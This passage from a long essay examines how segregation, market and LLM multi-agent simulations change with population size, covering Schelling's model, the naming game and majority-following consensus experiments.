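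When agents see only their immediate neighbours, most cascades soon stop, which would explain why patches stay small on a large board. Rifaki also measured the distance over which the local mix of types fades, which ranged from three squares (at τ = 0.30) to six (at τ = 0.60). These distances are weaker evidence for small patches than they seem, because the measurements went no further than twelve squares. At τ = 0.50, areas of a single type also stretched right across the 80×80 board, which an area can do even if it is narrow and winding.

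### Mistakes and waiting time

In all of these proofs, agents never act against their own interest. Real people do, and so does any agent that occasionally misreads its surroundings. The earliest theorems about Schelling's model allow for such behavior, and they show that segregation becomes total given enough time, which seems to contradict all the results above.

The game theorist H. Peyton Young analysed a ring on which each agent sees one neighbour on either side and is happy if at least one of them is like itself. As Brandt and colleagues describe the model, two randomly chosen agents always trade places if this makes both happy. They may also make a trade that leaves someone unhappy, but the probability is small, and it is smaller the more harm the trade does. Young showed that as these harmful trades become rarer, the ring in the long run spends nearly all its time split into one block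 of each type. Junfu Zhang extended the result to two dimensions, where the favoured arrangements have the shortest possible border between the types.

Rare mistakes can have a large effect. Without them, the ring stops at the first arrangement that leaves everyone content, which can be a patchwork. A mistake can move it out of that arrangement. Most mistakes undo themselves, but occasionally a few in a row let two patches merge. The ring can also go back from two blocks to many patches, but this takes a less likely combination of mistakes, so over a very long time the ring tends toward two blocks.

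Both sets of theorems are right because they answer different questions. Brandt and colleagues ask where the agents come to rest for increasingly large n, while Young keeps n fixed and asks what happens as time goes to infinity.

The length of the wait depends on how many mistakes it takes to get out of a patchwork. If it takes five in a row, each with a probability of one in a hundred, escaping would take about ten billion attempts. Immorlica and colleagues cite work by Markus Möbius and Tanya Rosenblat, who observed that populations in these models quickly become moderately segregated and then stay that way for an exponential number of steps before becoming totally segregated. They also point out that maps of real cities are much more irregular than this end state. A city may not exist long enough to reach it.

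Bhakta, Miracle and Randall, in *Clustering and Mixing Times for Segregation Models on Z2*, proved a related result for boards where residents can leave, newcomers can arrive and houses can stand empty. If residents care only weakly about their neighbours' type, the board quickly settles into a mixed state and stays mixed, whatever its size. If they care strongly and want at least half of their neighbours to be like them, one type comes to dominate the board, and the time to reach long-run equilibrium grows exponentially with the board's width.

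A city is slow to go from mostly red to mostly blue because it has to pass through a stage in which a border runs all the way from one side to the other. Every extra unit of border makes an arrangement less likely, and a border across a wide city has many units. The exponential time is therefore how long a segregated city takes to switch from one majority color to the other. A mixed city could become segregated in much less time.

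Some kinds of extra movement produce segregation much faster than rare mistakes do. One example is the looser moving rule that Dall'Asta and colleagues used to get a board of a million squares to divide. Mistakes can even slow sorting at first. Holden and Sheffield note that if agents sometimes choose a type at random, the early stage of sorting looks much the same but takes longer.

Whether cities divide "only when they are small" therefore depends on τ and on whether agents make mistakes. On a ring with τ = 1/2 and agents who never make mistakes, only small cities divide, and small means a few times w. The claim also holds at τ = 0.40, but there a small city may have millions of agents. It is false at τ = 0.60, since any large ring eventually splits in two. If agents make rare mistakes, a city can remain a patchwork for longer than anyone will observe it and still be moving toward complete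 division.

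## The argument from Schelling's cities to AI populations, premise by premise

Someone who runs fifty AI agents and draws a conclusion about a million may be repeating the mistake of reading a whole city off an 8×8 board. How much Schelling's cities have to do with it depends on what is being claimed. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. When agents need three like neighbours out of eight and stop moving once they have them, an 8×8 city usually divides in two and a 100×100 city does not.
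2. Agents in both cities follow the same rule at the same density, so the difference comes from the number of agents.

**Weak conclusion:** a small simulation alone does not establish that a whole-population outcome will appear when n is large.

3. An AI agent responds to a limited number of others, and that number does not grow with the population.
4. AI agents make their mistakes independently of one another.
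5. An AI agent follows a fixed rule and stops acting once the rule is satisfied.

**Strong conclusion:** large populations of AI agents will show milder whole-population effects than small ones.

The weak conclusion is only that what happens in a small population doesn't always happen in a large one. One counterexample is enough to show this, and it doesn't have to involve AI. It also doesn't matter that the result is for one threshold, or that real families don't choose homes this way.

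The word "alone" matters because a small simulation combined with a proof, or with a series of larger runs, may establish a good deal. The weak conclusion also allows for error in either direction. On some rings, a million agents usually stay mixed while many billions would sort into patches, so the smaller population understates the effect.

The strong conclusion predicts a direction, namely that large AI populations will be milder. Schelling's cities support that prediction only if AI populations resemble them in the ways that keep patches small. Without that resemblance, large AI populations might still be milder, but the cities would give no reason to expect it.

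### Markets that change as traders are added

The problem in the counterexample also occurs outside checkerboard models. Economists and physicists ran into it in the 1990s with simulated stock markets, which they had built to explain features that price records share across countries. For example, large price changes are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent days come in clusters.

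*Finite-size effects in Monte Carlo simulations of two stock market models* (Egenter, Lux and Stauffer, 1999) varied the number of investors in two of these markets. One was the Kim–Markowitz model, designed to study the crash of October 1987. Some of its investors keep half their wealth in shares, so they buy when the price falls, while the others sell when it falls to protect a minimum level of wealth. In the other, the Lux–Marchesi model, some traders buy whenever the price is below what they think the asset is worth, while others follow trends and the mood of the crowd. Traders switch to whichever approach looks more profitable. As the number of investors went to infinity, some quantities began to oscillate almost periodically.

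*Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* (Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, 2007), a later review co-written by Lux and Stauffer, concludes more broadly that the interesting behaviour appears only within a certain range of n and in most cases disappears when n is realistically large. In the Lux–Marchesi model, price fluctuations shrink as traders are added and eventually die out, and price changes then follow a bell curve. A likely reason is that chance imbalances between optimists and pessimists grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders, while the pull of traders who buy below the estimated value grows in direct proportion to that number.

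The review describes a third case, a model by Levy, Levy and Solomon in which three groups of investors remember the last 10, 141 and 256 periods. With 100 investors, prices seemed to move chaotically. When Hellthaler raised the number to 1,000, prices rose and fell in regular cycles. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) cites five studies on how finite-size effects produce the realistic features of such markets.

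These cases support the weak conclusion, but they don't all show milder effects in larger populations. Samanidou and colleagues also reran the Kim–Markowitz model with 150 traders and with 1,500. In the small market, when half the traders followed a strategy of selling as prices fall, volatility was high at first but dropped sharply after about 15 trading periods because so many traders had gone bankrupt. In the large market, a smaller share went bankrupt, and the markets containing these traders were clearly more volatile than those without them. A simulation of only 150 traders would therefore have underestimated the strategy's effect on volatility. The researchers conjecture that this effect grows with the size of the market.

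Their review also gives a reason not to assume that a larger n is always more realistic. A few hundred professional speculators cause most of the movement in real markets, while the millions of families who own shares cause little. If so, a market of a few hundred simulated traders may be more realistic than one of a million. The same could be true of AI agents if a few hundred of them place most of the orders or write most of the messages that the others read.

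### What "the same system, but larger" leaves open

When Singh and colleagues enlarged their city, they kept the agents' view, the vacancy rates and the stopping rule the same, so the large city differed from the small one only in size. Most systems don't have such an obvious way to grow.

A version of Schelling's model in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) shows how many ways there can be. LLM agents live in blocks, each with room for a fixed number of residents, and at every step an agent decides whether to stay or move to another block. The number of agents is

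n = number of blocks × places per block × share of places filled.

Suppose there are 50 blocks with 20 places each, and half the places are filled, which makes 500 agents. A researcher could get to 1,000 by adding another 50 blocks, enlarging every block to 40 places, or filling every place. Each result could be called the same system with twice as many agents. But extra blocks leave each agent's surroundings unchanged, while larger blocks give each agent twice as many neighbours, if it judges its block as a whole. If every place is filled, no agent can move.

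The agents in this model also share a message board. At each step, an agent can post a message, like another agent's message, or do nothing. The program then ranks the messages by likes and deletes the lower half. If a population ten times larger still has only one board, a popular message can reach ten times as many agents, and a new message has far more competitors. If every district gets its own board, a message can reach no more agents than before.

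Simulated markets involve a similar choice about the price, which all the traders share. In the Lux–Marchesi model, the price responds to the total gap between buying and selling. If 60 percent of trend followers are optimistic and each places one order, the gap is 20 orders with 100 trend followers and 2,000 with 10,000, so the same split of opinion pushes the price a hundred times as hard. Samanidou and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In one of their versions of the Kim–Markowitz model, the program divides the gap by the total number of shares. As long as the number of shares grows with the number of traders, a given split of opinion then moves the price by the same amount in a market of any size. Whether a large simulated market is calmer or more volatile than a small one could therefore depend on whether the program includes this one division.

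Experimenters must also decide how long to run each simulation. If one randomly chosen agent acts at each step, 1,000 steps give each of 50 agents about 20 turns, but in a population of 5,000 most agents would never act. The large population would look stable only because the simulation had hardly started. Giving every agent the same number of turns may not be enough, since in some versions of Schelling's model a board twice as wide takes about four times as long to segregate.

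Finally, many simulations contain a few special agents, and either their number or their share can stay fixed as the population grows. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a platform for social simulations, includes one that reproduces online reactions to events such as the MeToo movement. Of its 1,000 users, the 300 most influential are LLM agents, and the other 700 update their opinions by simple mathematical rules. In the study this simulation is based on, researchers kept the number of LLM agents at 300 while adding more and more ordinary users. The simulated opinion trend matched the real one only slightly less closely as the population grew.

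That result applies to a population in which LLM agents are a shrinking minority. If they stayed at 30 percent, a population of a million would include 300,000 of them. Both cases occur in practice. A company that runs twenty accounts on a forum may still run twenty when the forum is a hundred times larger, but if a third of the members use an AI assistant, the number of assistants grows with the forum.

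### Agents who see more as the population grows

Schelling's patches can stay small in a large city because each agent sees only a small part of it. The proof by Brandt and colleagues that patches on a ring have a limited length assumes that the distance each agent sees, w, is much smaller than the number of agents, n. If agents see further as the population grows, the theorem no longer applies.

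The reasoning in Brandt and colleagues' proof still suggests what would happen if agents' neighbourhoods grew with the population. Suppose each agent sees a tenth of the ring in each direction, so w = n/10. At τ = 1/2, a firewall then has more than n/10 members, so at most nine fit on the ring. The two types have to alternate, so the maximum is eight. If the settled ring consists entirely of firewalls, the average patch holds at least an eighth of the population, whether n is a thousand or a million. Brandt and colleagues do not prove this. It is an inference from how their proof works, but it suggests that patches can remain a sizeable fraction of the population as n grows.

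Some AI agents resemble Schelling's short-sighted ones. An agent in a simulated town, for example, may meet only the few others in the same room. But an agent that reads a market price or a list of the most popular messages is responding to something the whole population produced. Such an agent can be affected by what happens at the other end of the city even if no patch spreads that far.

Being able to see everyone removes Schelling's reason for expecting the effect to be mild, but it doesn't guarantee a strong effect in a large population. In the Lux–Marchesi model, every trend follower responds to the average mood of all trend followers, and large markets still became calm.

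### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a situation. If the mistakes are independent, the share of agents who get it wrong will nearly always be between 9 and 11 percent, and adding agents makes that share more predictable. If all 10,000 are copies of one model and the mistake comes from something they have in common, they may all be wrong 10 percent of the time and all be right otherwise, in which case adding copies does not make the share more predictable.

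A population of copies could leave a patchwork far sooner than the theorems about rare, independent mistakes suggest. Five independent mistakes in a row, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, happen about once in ten billion attempts. But if five copies misread the same event in the same way, all five mistakes happen together about once in a hundred attempts.

In a small test reported in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) found that some language models repeated the same mistake. They tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, all small enough to run on a laptop. They told each model to play an agent who likes only blue or only red, gave it a message from another agent and asked whether the sender was similar or different. One message praised the sky and said that fire was not beautiful. A red agent should count its sender as different, but the two smallest models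 counted it as similar in all three trials. Both were right every time when playing a blue agent. The two larger models made no mistakes in any of the tests.

The researchers had set the models to choose the most probable answer, so it isn't surprising that they repeated themselves. But a company could deploy copies with the same setting. In a city of such agents, every red agent would misjudge the same message in the same way, while the blue agents would not. Because these errors would not be random, they would amount to a different rule, and a larger population would not average them out.

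It is less clear whether models from different companies also err together. *SocioVerse2* reports a test in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B each took over the agents' decisions in ten classic simulations. The researchers scored how closely the results matched the average of the rule-based runs, with 1 as a perfect match. The three models averaged 0.898, 0.900 and 0.885, while individual rule-based runs averaged 0.911. The models also tended to score high or low on the same simulations, and all three did badly on a prisoner's dilemma tournament.

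That could mean they share weaknesses, but some of the simulations were hard to match. The rule-based runs also had their lowest score on the model of opinion change, where a tiny disturbance can alter the final number of opinion groups. Two models can also get the same low score while making different mistakes.

Even identical copies don't always fail together, because they rarely have identical inputs. Copies with different neighbours, memories and instructions may decide quite differently. Independence is therefore most doubtful when many agents respond to the same message, price or piece of news.

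### Language models on Schelling's board

Whether LLM agents follow a fixed rule is easier to test, since researchers can put them on Schelling's board. In the *SocioVerse2* version, the board is 20×20 and τ is 3/8. When the language model received the same neighbourhood statistics as the original rule, everyone was satisfied by step 12, much as with the rule. The researchers then described the neighbourhood in ordinary language and gave each agent a personality, including how patient it was and how much it minded the cost of moving. These agents moved less readily and took until step 18, but the board ended up just as segregated. (The paper gives the number of agents as 400, which would leave no empty squares, so the real number was presumably lower.)

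This is the best evidence that an LLM agent can behave like one of Schelling's coins. Blando and colleagues also found no difference between a city with a language model in it and one without, but their test was much weaker. They replaced only one of about 320 agents, and the model only sorted that agent's neighbours into similar and different. In both cities, the share of contented agents rose from about 65 percent to nearly 100 percent. One agent is 0.3 percent of the population, and the researchers' estimates had a margin up to ten percentage points wide, so they would have missed almost any effect this agent had.

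Their timings help explain why such boards are small. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, or about 7.3 seconds per decision. At that speed, a single run with 320 LLM agents making decisions one after another would take about 40 hours.

Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, avoided this cost by not running a language model for each agent. They described a neighbourhood to five models current in 2024 and asked each to rate how willing a resident would be to move. The residents were young or old, male or female, white or black, religious or atheist, libertarian or authoritarian. The researchers averaged ten answers for each group and used the result as the threshold for 360 rule-following agents on a 20×20 board.

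All five models led to about the same amount of segregation, with average scores between 0.269 and 0.284. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, a score of 0.28 means that the share of like neighbours rose from 51 percent to only about 60 percent, yet they call the outcome highly segregated. Their example of the ordinary Schelling rule, on the same board with τ = 0.375, reached 77 percent.

They also varied how many agents followed the advice of GPT-4o, and found that segregation increased once more than 40 percent did. The remaining agents chose at random whether to move. Random moves keep breaking up segregated areas, so the 40 percent threshold may mostly reflect how much random movement segregation can withstand. Theyested only one board size, so we also can't tell whether the threshold depends on the share of agents who follow the advice or on their number, which was 144 at 40 percent.

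In contrast, an anonymised draft called *Social Context Matters* reports that segregation depends heavily on who the agents are supposed to be. Its 50 agents lived on a 15×15 board, and one language model made their decisions. The researchers changed the description of the two groups and measured the share of neighbouring pairs that were of the same type:

| The two groups | Pairs of the same type |
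|---|---|
| High-income and working-class | 54% |
| Red and blue teams | 68% |
| Asian American and Hispanic | 82% |
| White and Black | 82% |
| Liberal and conservative | 93% |

The figures should be treated with caution. The draft also says that an average of 61.6 agents in the political version had no neighbour of the other type, although there were only 50 agents. Less than a quarter of the board was occupied, so an agent had fewer than two neighbours on average.

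Differences in the prompts may explain much of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues, who told their models to consider only the neighbours' type. In *Social Context Matters*, the prompt for liberals and conservatives mentioned shared values and the political climate, and the prompt for the income groups mentioned property values and local amenities. The agents may have been responding to these hints as much as to the groups themselves.

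An LLM agent has no single threshold because its behaviour depends on the prompt. In Schelling's model, raising the threshold by one neighbour can determine whether a large city divides. The same language model might therefore produce a patchwork with one prompt and a divided city with another.

Some of Schelling's cities form much larger areas when contented agents keep moving, and LLM agents may keep moving too. In the income version of *Social Context Matters*, they were still moving after 1,000 steps.

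None of these experiments allowed for the ways an LLM agent could change its mind. A coin on Schelling's board responds only to the squares around it, but an LLM agent with a memory might demand more neighbours like itself after a bad experience. If it read that the city was dividing, it might move to resist the division, or hurry to the side where it expected to be welcome.

None of these studies compared boards of different sizes either, and most of their figures are local measures. The studies show that language models can produce segregation on boards of 225 to 400 squares. Testing whether those models would divide a board of 10,000 squares would require larger boards and a measure of the whole population.

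### What happens in real cities

Real cities could in principle show whether a fixed rule correctly describes growth, but few empirical studies explicitly test Schelling's models. Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru (2024) found this in *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation*, after collecting 2,787 publications that cite his two original papers. The models are difficult to test because they deliberately leave out income and organised discrimination, which both affect where people live.

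Brandt and colleagues point out that studies of housing in large populations consistently find patterns between random mixing and complete segregation. A patchwork would fit this finding, but so would the results of many other processes.

The most detailed comparison of large and small cities measures whom people encounter during the day. Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*, used location data from the phones of 9.6 million people in 382 American metropolitan areas. They counted an encounter whenever two phones were within 50 metres and five minutes of each other, and found 1.6 billion. They estimated each person's economic status from the rental value of their home. Their segregation score is the correlation between a person's status and the average status of the people they encounter, so it is 0 if rich and poor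 meet the same mix of people and 1 if everyone meets only people of the same status.

Larger cities were more segregated. The segregation score was 67 percent higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 residents, and the relationship held when the researchers controlled for other differences between cities.

Nilforoshan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of places to go. An average resident of one of the ten largest areas has 22 times as many restaurants within ten kilometres of home as a resident of a small one, and those restaurants vary more in how well-off their customers are. New York has enough customers for both a ten-dollar lunch counter and a thousand-dollar tasting menu, while a small town may have one restaurant where everybody eats. The same pattern appears across kinds of places. A typical metropolitan area has 16 times as many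 churches and other religious organisations as stadiums, and the religious organisations are 75 percent more segregated.

This doesn't contradict the result about Schelling's large cities, because the study measures daily encounters, not housing. Only 2.4 percent of the encounters happened while both people were in their home neighbourhood. The score is also a local measure, so it can't show whether a city has split into two territories.

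The finding also has an exception. Renninger, Neira and Arcaute (2024), in *The role of central places in exposure segregation*, analysed data from the same company but measured segregation by the incomes of each place's visitors. They confirmed that segregation rises with city size for restaurants, supermarkets and convenience stores, but not in central business districts. Office jobs bring people from all over the city to the centre, where they also eat lunch.

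Renninger and colleagues also question Nilforoshan and colleagues' proposal to build shopping centres between rich and poor neighbourhoods. Cities with well-placed centres do tend to have more mixing. But for individual restaurants, Renninger and colleagues found only a weak relationship between location and mixing (a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.70 for supermarkets), so they doubt that location is the cause. This criticism does not affect the explanation based on the choice of restaurants, although that explanation also relies on comparing existing cities.

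If the explanation is right, people in large cities need not have stronger preferences than people in small towns. They may follow the same rule but have more options to apply it to. Schelling's boards have no equivalent, because a larger board only adds more squares of the same kind.

A growing population of AI agents could gain options in the same way. Fifty agents might all use one marketplace because the researchers built only one, while millions might support separate marketplaces for agents from different developers or with different budgets. This is a guess based on the restaurant analogy. If it happened, the large population would be more divided than the small one, and researchers would not discover this by adding more agents to the original marketplace.

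## Conventions and consensus when any agent can meet any other

On Schelling's board, an agent lives beside the same few squares until it moves, so a large city has room for many separate patches. Many AI agents will have no fixed neighbours. A personal assistant that arranges meetings, for example, may deal with a different stranger's assistant every time. If any agent can meet any other, a minority custom has no separate area where it can survive, and adding agents can have the opposite effect to that in Schelling's cities.

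### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a population comes to share a convention, such as a name for a new object, without anyone in charge. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play it in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice.

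Before every choice, the language model receives a prompt with the rules and a record of the agent's last five meetings, but no mention of a population. An earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), includes a sample prompt that describes a long game with a single "Player 2", so the model receives several partners' choices as if one player had made them all. Agents score points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the population.

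All the agents in a population used the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). The researchers chose eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as *man* and *woman*, because earlier work had found such pairs especially prone to bias.

Calling the language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large populations, but an agent's choice depends only on its memory of up to five meetings. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, since each of the two agents chooses between two words. An agent's memory can therefore take only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms.

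Flint and colleagues measured the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory and stored the results in a table. In the simulation, an agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word with the stored probability. It is a surrogate agent, a statistical rule that is fitted to an LLM agent's measured decisions and replaces it because the rule takes little compute. According to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, the team ran populations of two to a million agents.

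The table seems to be an accurate substitute for live calls to the model. Flint and colleagues (2025) had Phi-4 choose between *his* and *her* 1,000 times for each of 64 memories. Its choices differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four of the memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. The researchers also ran some populations with live calls, and these settled on each word about as often as populations that used the table. But they did only 20 or 50 live runs at each size, so they could have missed small differences.

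### Larger populations are more predictable

In one experiment, GPT-4o agents chose between *White* and *African*. A single agent with no history had almost no preference. The share of populations that settled on *African* nevertheless rose steadily with n:

| Agents (n) | Populations that settled on *African* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The agents came to share one word at every population size, so a researcher could have correctly predicted from runs with ten agents that a thousand would agree. Those runs would have been a poor guide to which word the thousand would choose. *African* won 72 percent of the ten-agent runs, but a population of 1,000 would not split 72 to 28, and its chance of settling on *White* would not be 28 percent.

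For every model and word pair, Flint and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, a population that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. Two agents were enough when Llama agents chose between *short* and *tall*, but the outcome remained uncertain up to about 10,000 agents when Qwen agents chose between *Black* and *White*.

Testing one agent alone doesn't show which word a population will settle on. For *her* and *his*, individual agents had nearly the same preferences in all four models, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on *her* while GPT and Llama populations settled on *his*. Individual Llama agents preferred *straight* to *gay*, and the smallest populations followed that preference. Populations of six or more settled on *gay* more often, so an experiment with four agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger populations.

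Some of this follows from older theory. In the classic naming game, where every agent has the same fixed leaning towards one word, a large population is also certain to settle on that word, even if the leaning is slight. Flint and colleagues know of no earlier model of this kind in which neutral agents developed a shared bias or a population reversed its members' preference.

Larger populations didn't always agree, though. When the words were *old* and *young* or *less* and *more*, Llama agents reached agreement less often as the population grew beyond a certain size. A small simulation would have wrongly predicted agreement for these pairs.

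For most pairs, the shared word becomes more certain as a naming-game population grows, whereas city-wide division in Schelling's model appears on an 8×8 board and disappears on a 100×100 one. Yet naming-game agents have as limited a view as Schelling's, since they remember five meetings whether n is ten or a million. So a limited view keeps effects local only if the agents also keep dealing with the same few others. An X in the middle of a patch of X's sees no O's, but if 30 percent of a freely mixing population use one word, seven in ten of their partners will use the other.

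A population with fixed contacts might therefore behave more like a city. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed identical LLM agents on a square grid, each holding a yes or a no, a setting where patches could form. Flint and colleagues suggest testing realistic networks and mixtures of different models next. They have already tested a version in which agents give each other a short reason for their choice, and larger populations again became more predictable.

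### Why luck decides small groups

When agents in a naming game have no preference, their first choices are close to coin tosses, which are lopsided more often in small groups. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that a population settles on *African* whenever at least 45 percent of its first choices are *African*. (The threshold could be below half because agents with mixed memories lean slightly towards that word.) The share of *African* would fall below 45 percent in 38 percent of runs with ten agents, 14 percent with 100, and less than 0.1 percent with 1,000. In the real game, luck also plays a part after the first choices, but the pattern is much like GPT-4o's.

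In a small group, a word that gets ahead early soon fills most agents' memories, and everyone is using it within a few rounds. In a large group, the first choices nearly cancel out, so the population stays mixed for longer and the model's slight biases have time to add up.

This also explains how a population can reverse its members' preference. When researchers test an agent in isolation, they measure its choice when its memory is empty, which is one of the 1,365 entries in the table. An agent uses that entry only for its first choice. In very small groups, the first choices often decide which word wins, so the isolated preference predicts the outcome fairly well. In larger groups, the outcome depends on the other 1,364 entries, which may favour the other word.

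Flint and colleagues calculated what happens as n grows without limit. They used mean-field theory, which treats every agent as responding to the population average. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term covers agents who lose memory k because a new meeting changes their record. The second covers agents who gain it. The chance that a meeting pairs an agent with memory i and a partner with memory j is xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent comes away with memory k. That probability comes straight from the stored table. (An agent that remembers only one word and hears it again ends up with the same memory, so it appears in both terms.)

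The equation includes neither n nor chance. If everyone starts with an empty memory, the shares can develop in only one way, so the same word must win every time. Chance matters in a real population because the actual shares differ from the calculated ones, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

The equation also shows whether agreement lasts. For most combinations of model and words, either only the winning word is stable or both words are. If only the winning word is stable, a few agents who deviate from the other word are enough to start a drift away from it. If both are stable, a population that already agrees on either word will keep it. Flint and colleagues (2025) calculated that both words were stable for GPT-4o in all eleven pairs. A large GPT-4o population that starts from scratch will settle on *African*, but one that already uses *White* should keep using it.

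When Llama agents choose between *less* and *more*, agreement on either word is unstable, so the population stays mixed. A small group can still reach unanimity by chance, which is probably why only the larger Llama populations failed to agree.

Agreement doesn't take much longer in a large population than in a small one. The typical time to agreement, counted in rounds that give each agent two meetings on average, grows with the logarithm of the population size n and levels off once the outcome is certain. So an experimenter is less likely to stop a large naming game too early than a large segregation model.

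### When every agent reads everyone's opinion

An earlier experiment had suggested that large populations of LLM agents can't agree at all. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first released in 2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". The agents had no memory. The program picked them one at a time, showed each a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support.

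With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so a 60 to 40 split gives m = 0.2. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent ignores the others and picks at random.

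A majority tends to grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. When an agent with β = 1 sees a 60 to 40 split, it joins the majority about 60 percent of the time, so on average the split stays as it is. With β = 3, it joins the majority 77 percent of the time, and the majority grows. Below 1, agents follow the majority too weakly to maintain it, and the population drifts back towards an even split.

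A lasting majority can still fall short of full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A population of n therefore has about n × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is fewer than one only if β is greater than ½ ln n. De Marzo and colleagues reached the same condition by a more careful calculation. Below that value, everyone agrees at once only by rare chance, and the wait for this grows exponentially with n.

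The required β therefore rises with n, from about 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the measured β fell as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues called the size at which the two values are equal the critical group size. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

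A population can exceed these limits and still agree almost completely, because the limits are based on unanimity, which gets harder to reach with every agent added. At GPT-4o's limit of 80 agents, the formula gives a population in which about 79 agree and one does not. A million agents with β = 3.5 would fall short of unanimity, with about 900 dissenters, even though 99.9 percent agreed.

### A size limit inside one agent's prompt

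Without the fall in β, a majority could last in a population of any size. Itkin measured β again in 2026, using the same prompt on six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the two newest, identified the majority perfectly at every list length, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. Itkin concluded that these three have no critical size. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, β declined as the list grew.

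Itkin puts the limit where β falls to 1 and the majority disappears, at about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for the other two. Most of the gap between 80 and 900 for GPT-4o may come from this looser definition, although Itkin also warns that the new measurements overestimate β in small groups. With β = 1.9, about 97 percent of a DeepSeek population would agree, however large it was, but the stricter standard of De Marzo and colleagues would put its limit at around 45 agents.

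β fell for the older models because they lost track of narrow majorities in long lists. Itkin found that they always followed a clear majority of 75 to 25, even in a long list. When Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt and kept the other agents, their opinions and the question the same, its β stopped falling and the limit disappeared.

Itkin calls this a limit of perception, but when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, it did as well with long lists as with short ones. De Marzo and colleagues had also found that list length made little difference when models only had to count. The trouble seems to arise when a model has to read the list and choose an opinion in the same step.

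Whichever explanation is right, a researcher can find this limit by showing a single agent an invented list of 1,000 opinions, split 550 to 450, and asking the question many times. But testing a single agent in Schelling's model can't reveal the size of a patch, because that depends on how agents' moves affect one another. An apparent finite-size effect of the group can therefore be a weakness of one model with long prompts. A newer model may not have this weakness, and a developer may be able to remove it by displaying a count of each opinion. It can't arise in the naming game, where the prompt is as short for a million agents as for ten.

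### Majorities and early choices that last

A large population that reliably ends in the same place from one starting point may end somewhere else from another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with opinions that mean something, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models have preferences about these, so the researchers added a term h for the model's bias:

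P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias has the same effect as extra votes for the preferred opinion. If h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split behaves like an unbiased agent that sees a 60 to 40 majority for that opinion.

Fifty agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70 percent started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended on one side and some on the other. When 90 percent did, nearly all stayed with it. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, agents running on the same model always ended up favouring renewables, whatever the starting split.

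The formula predicts that a population can stay on the side its agents don't prefer if β is above 1 and h is small enough. At β = 2, for example, h has to be less than about 0.27, the pull of a 63 to 37 majority. The condition held for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a Gemini model and 30 percent with GPT-5-mini. For these pairs, a researcher who simulates only evenly split populations will miss an outcome that a real population could reach, and adding agents won't reveal it.

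Early choices can have a similar effect even when every population starts the same way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. LLM agents took turns looking at the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In some of these populations, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

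For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents in both of these conditions, as well as one population of 1,440 in which agents saw no recommendations. Two random halves of that larger population liked almost the same songs, but separate populations of the same model favoured different songs when agents could see the counts.

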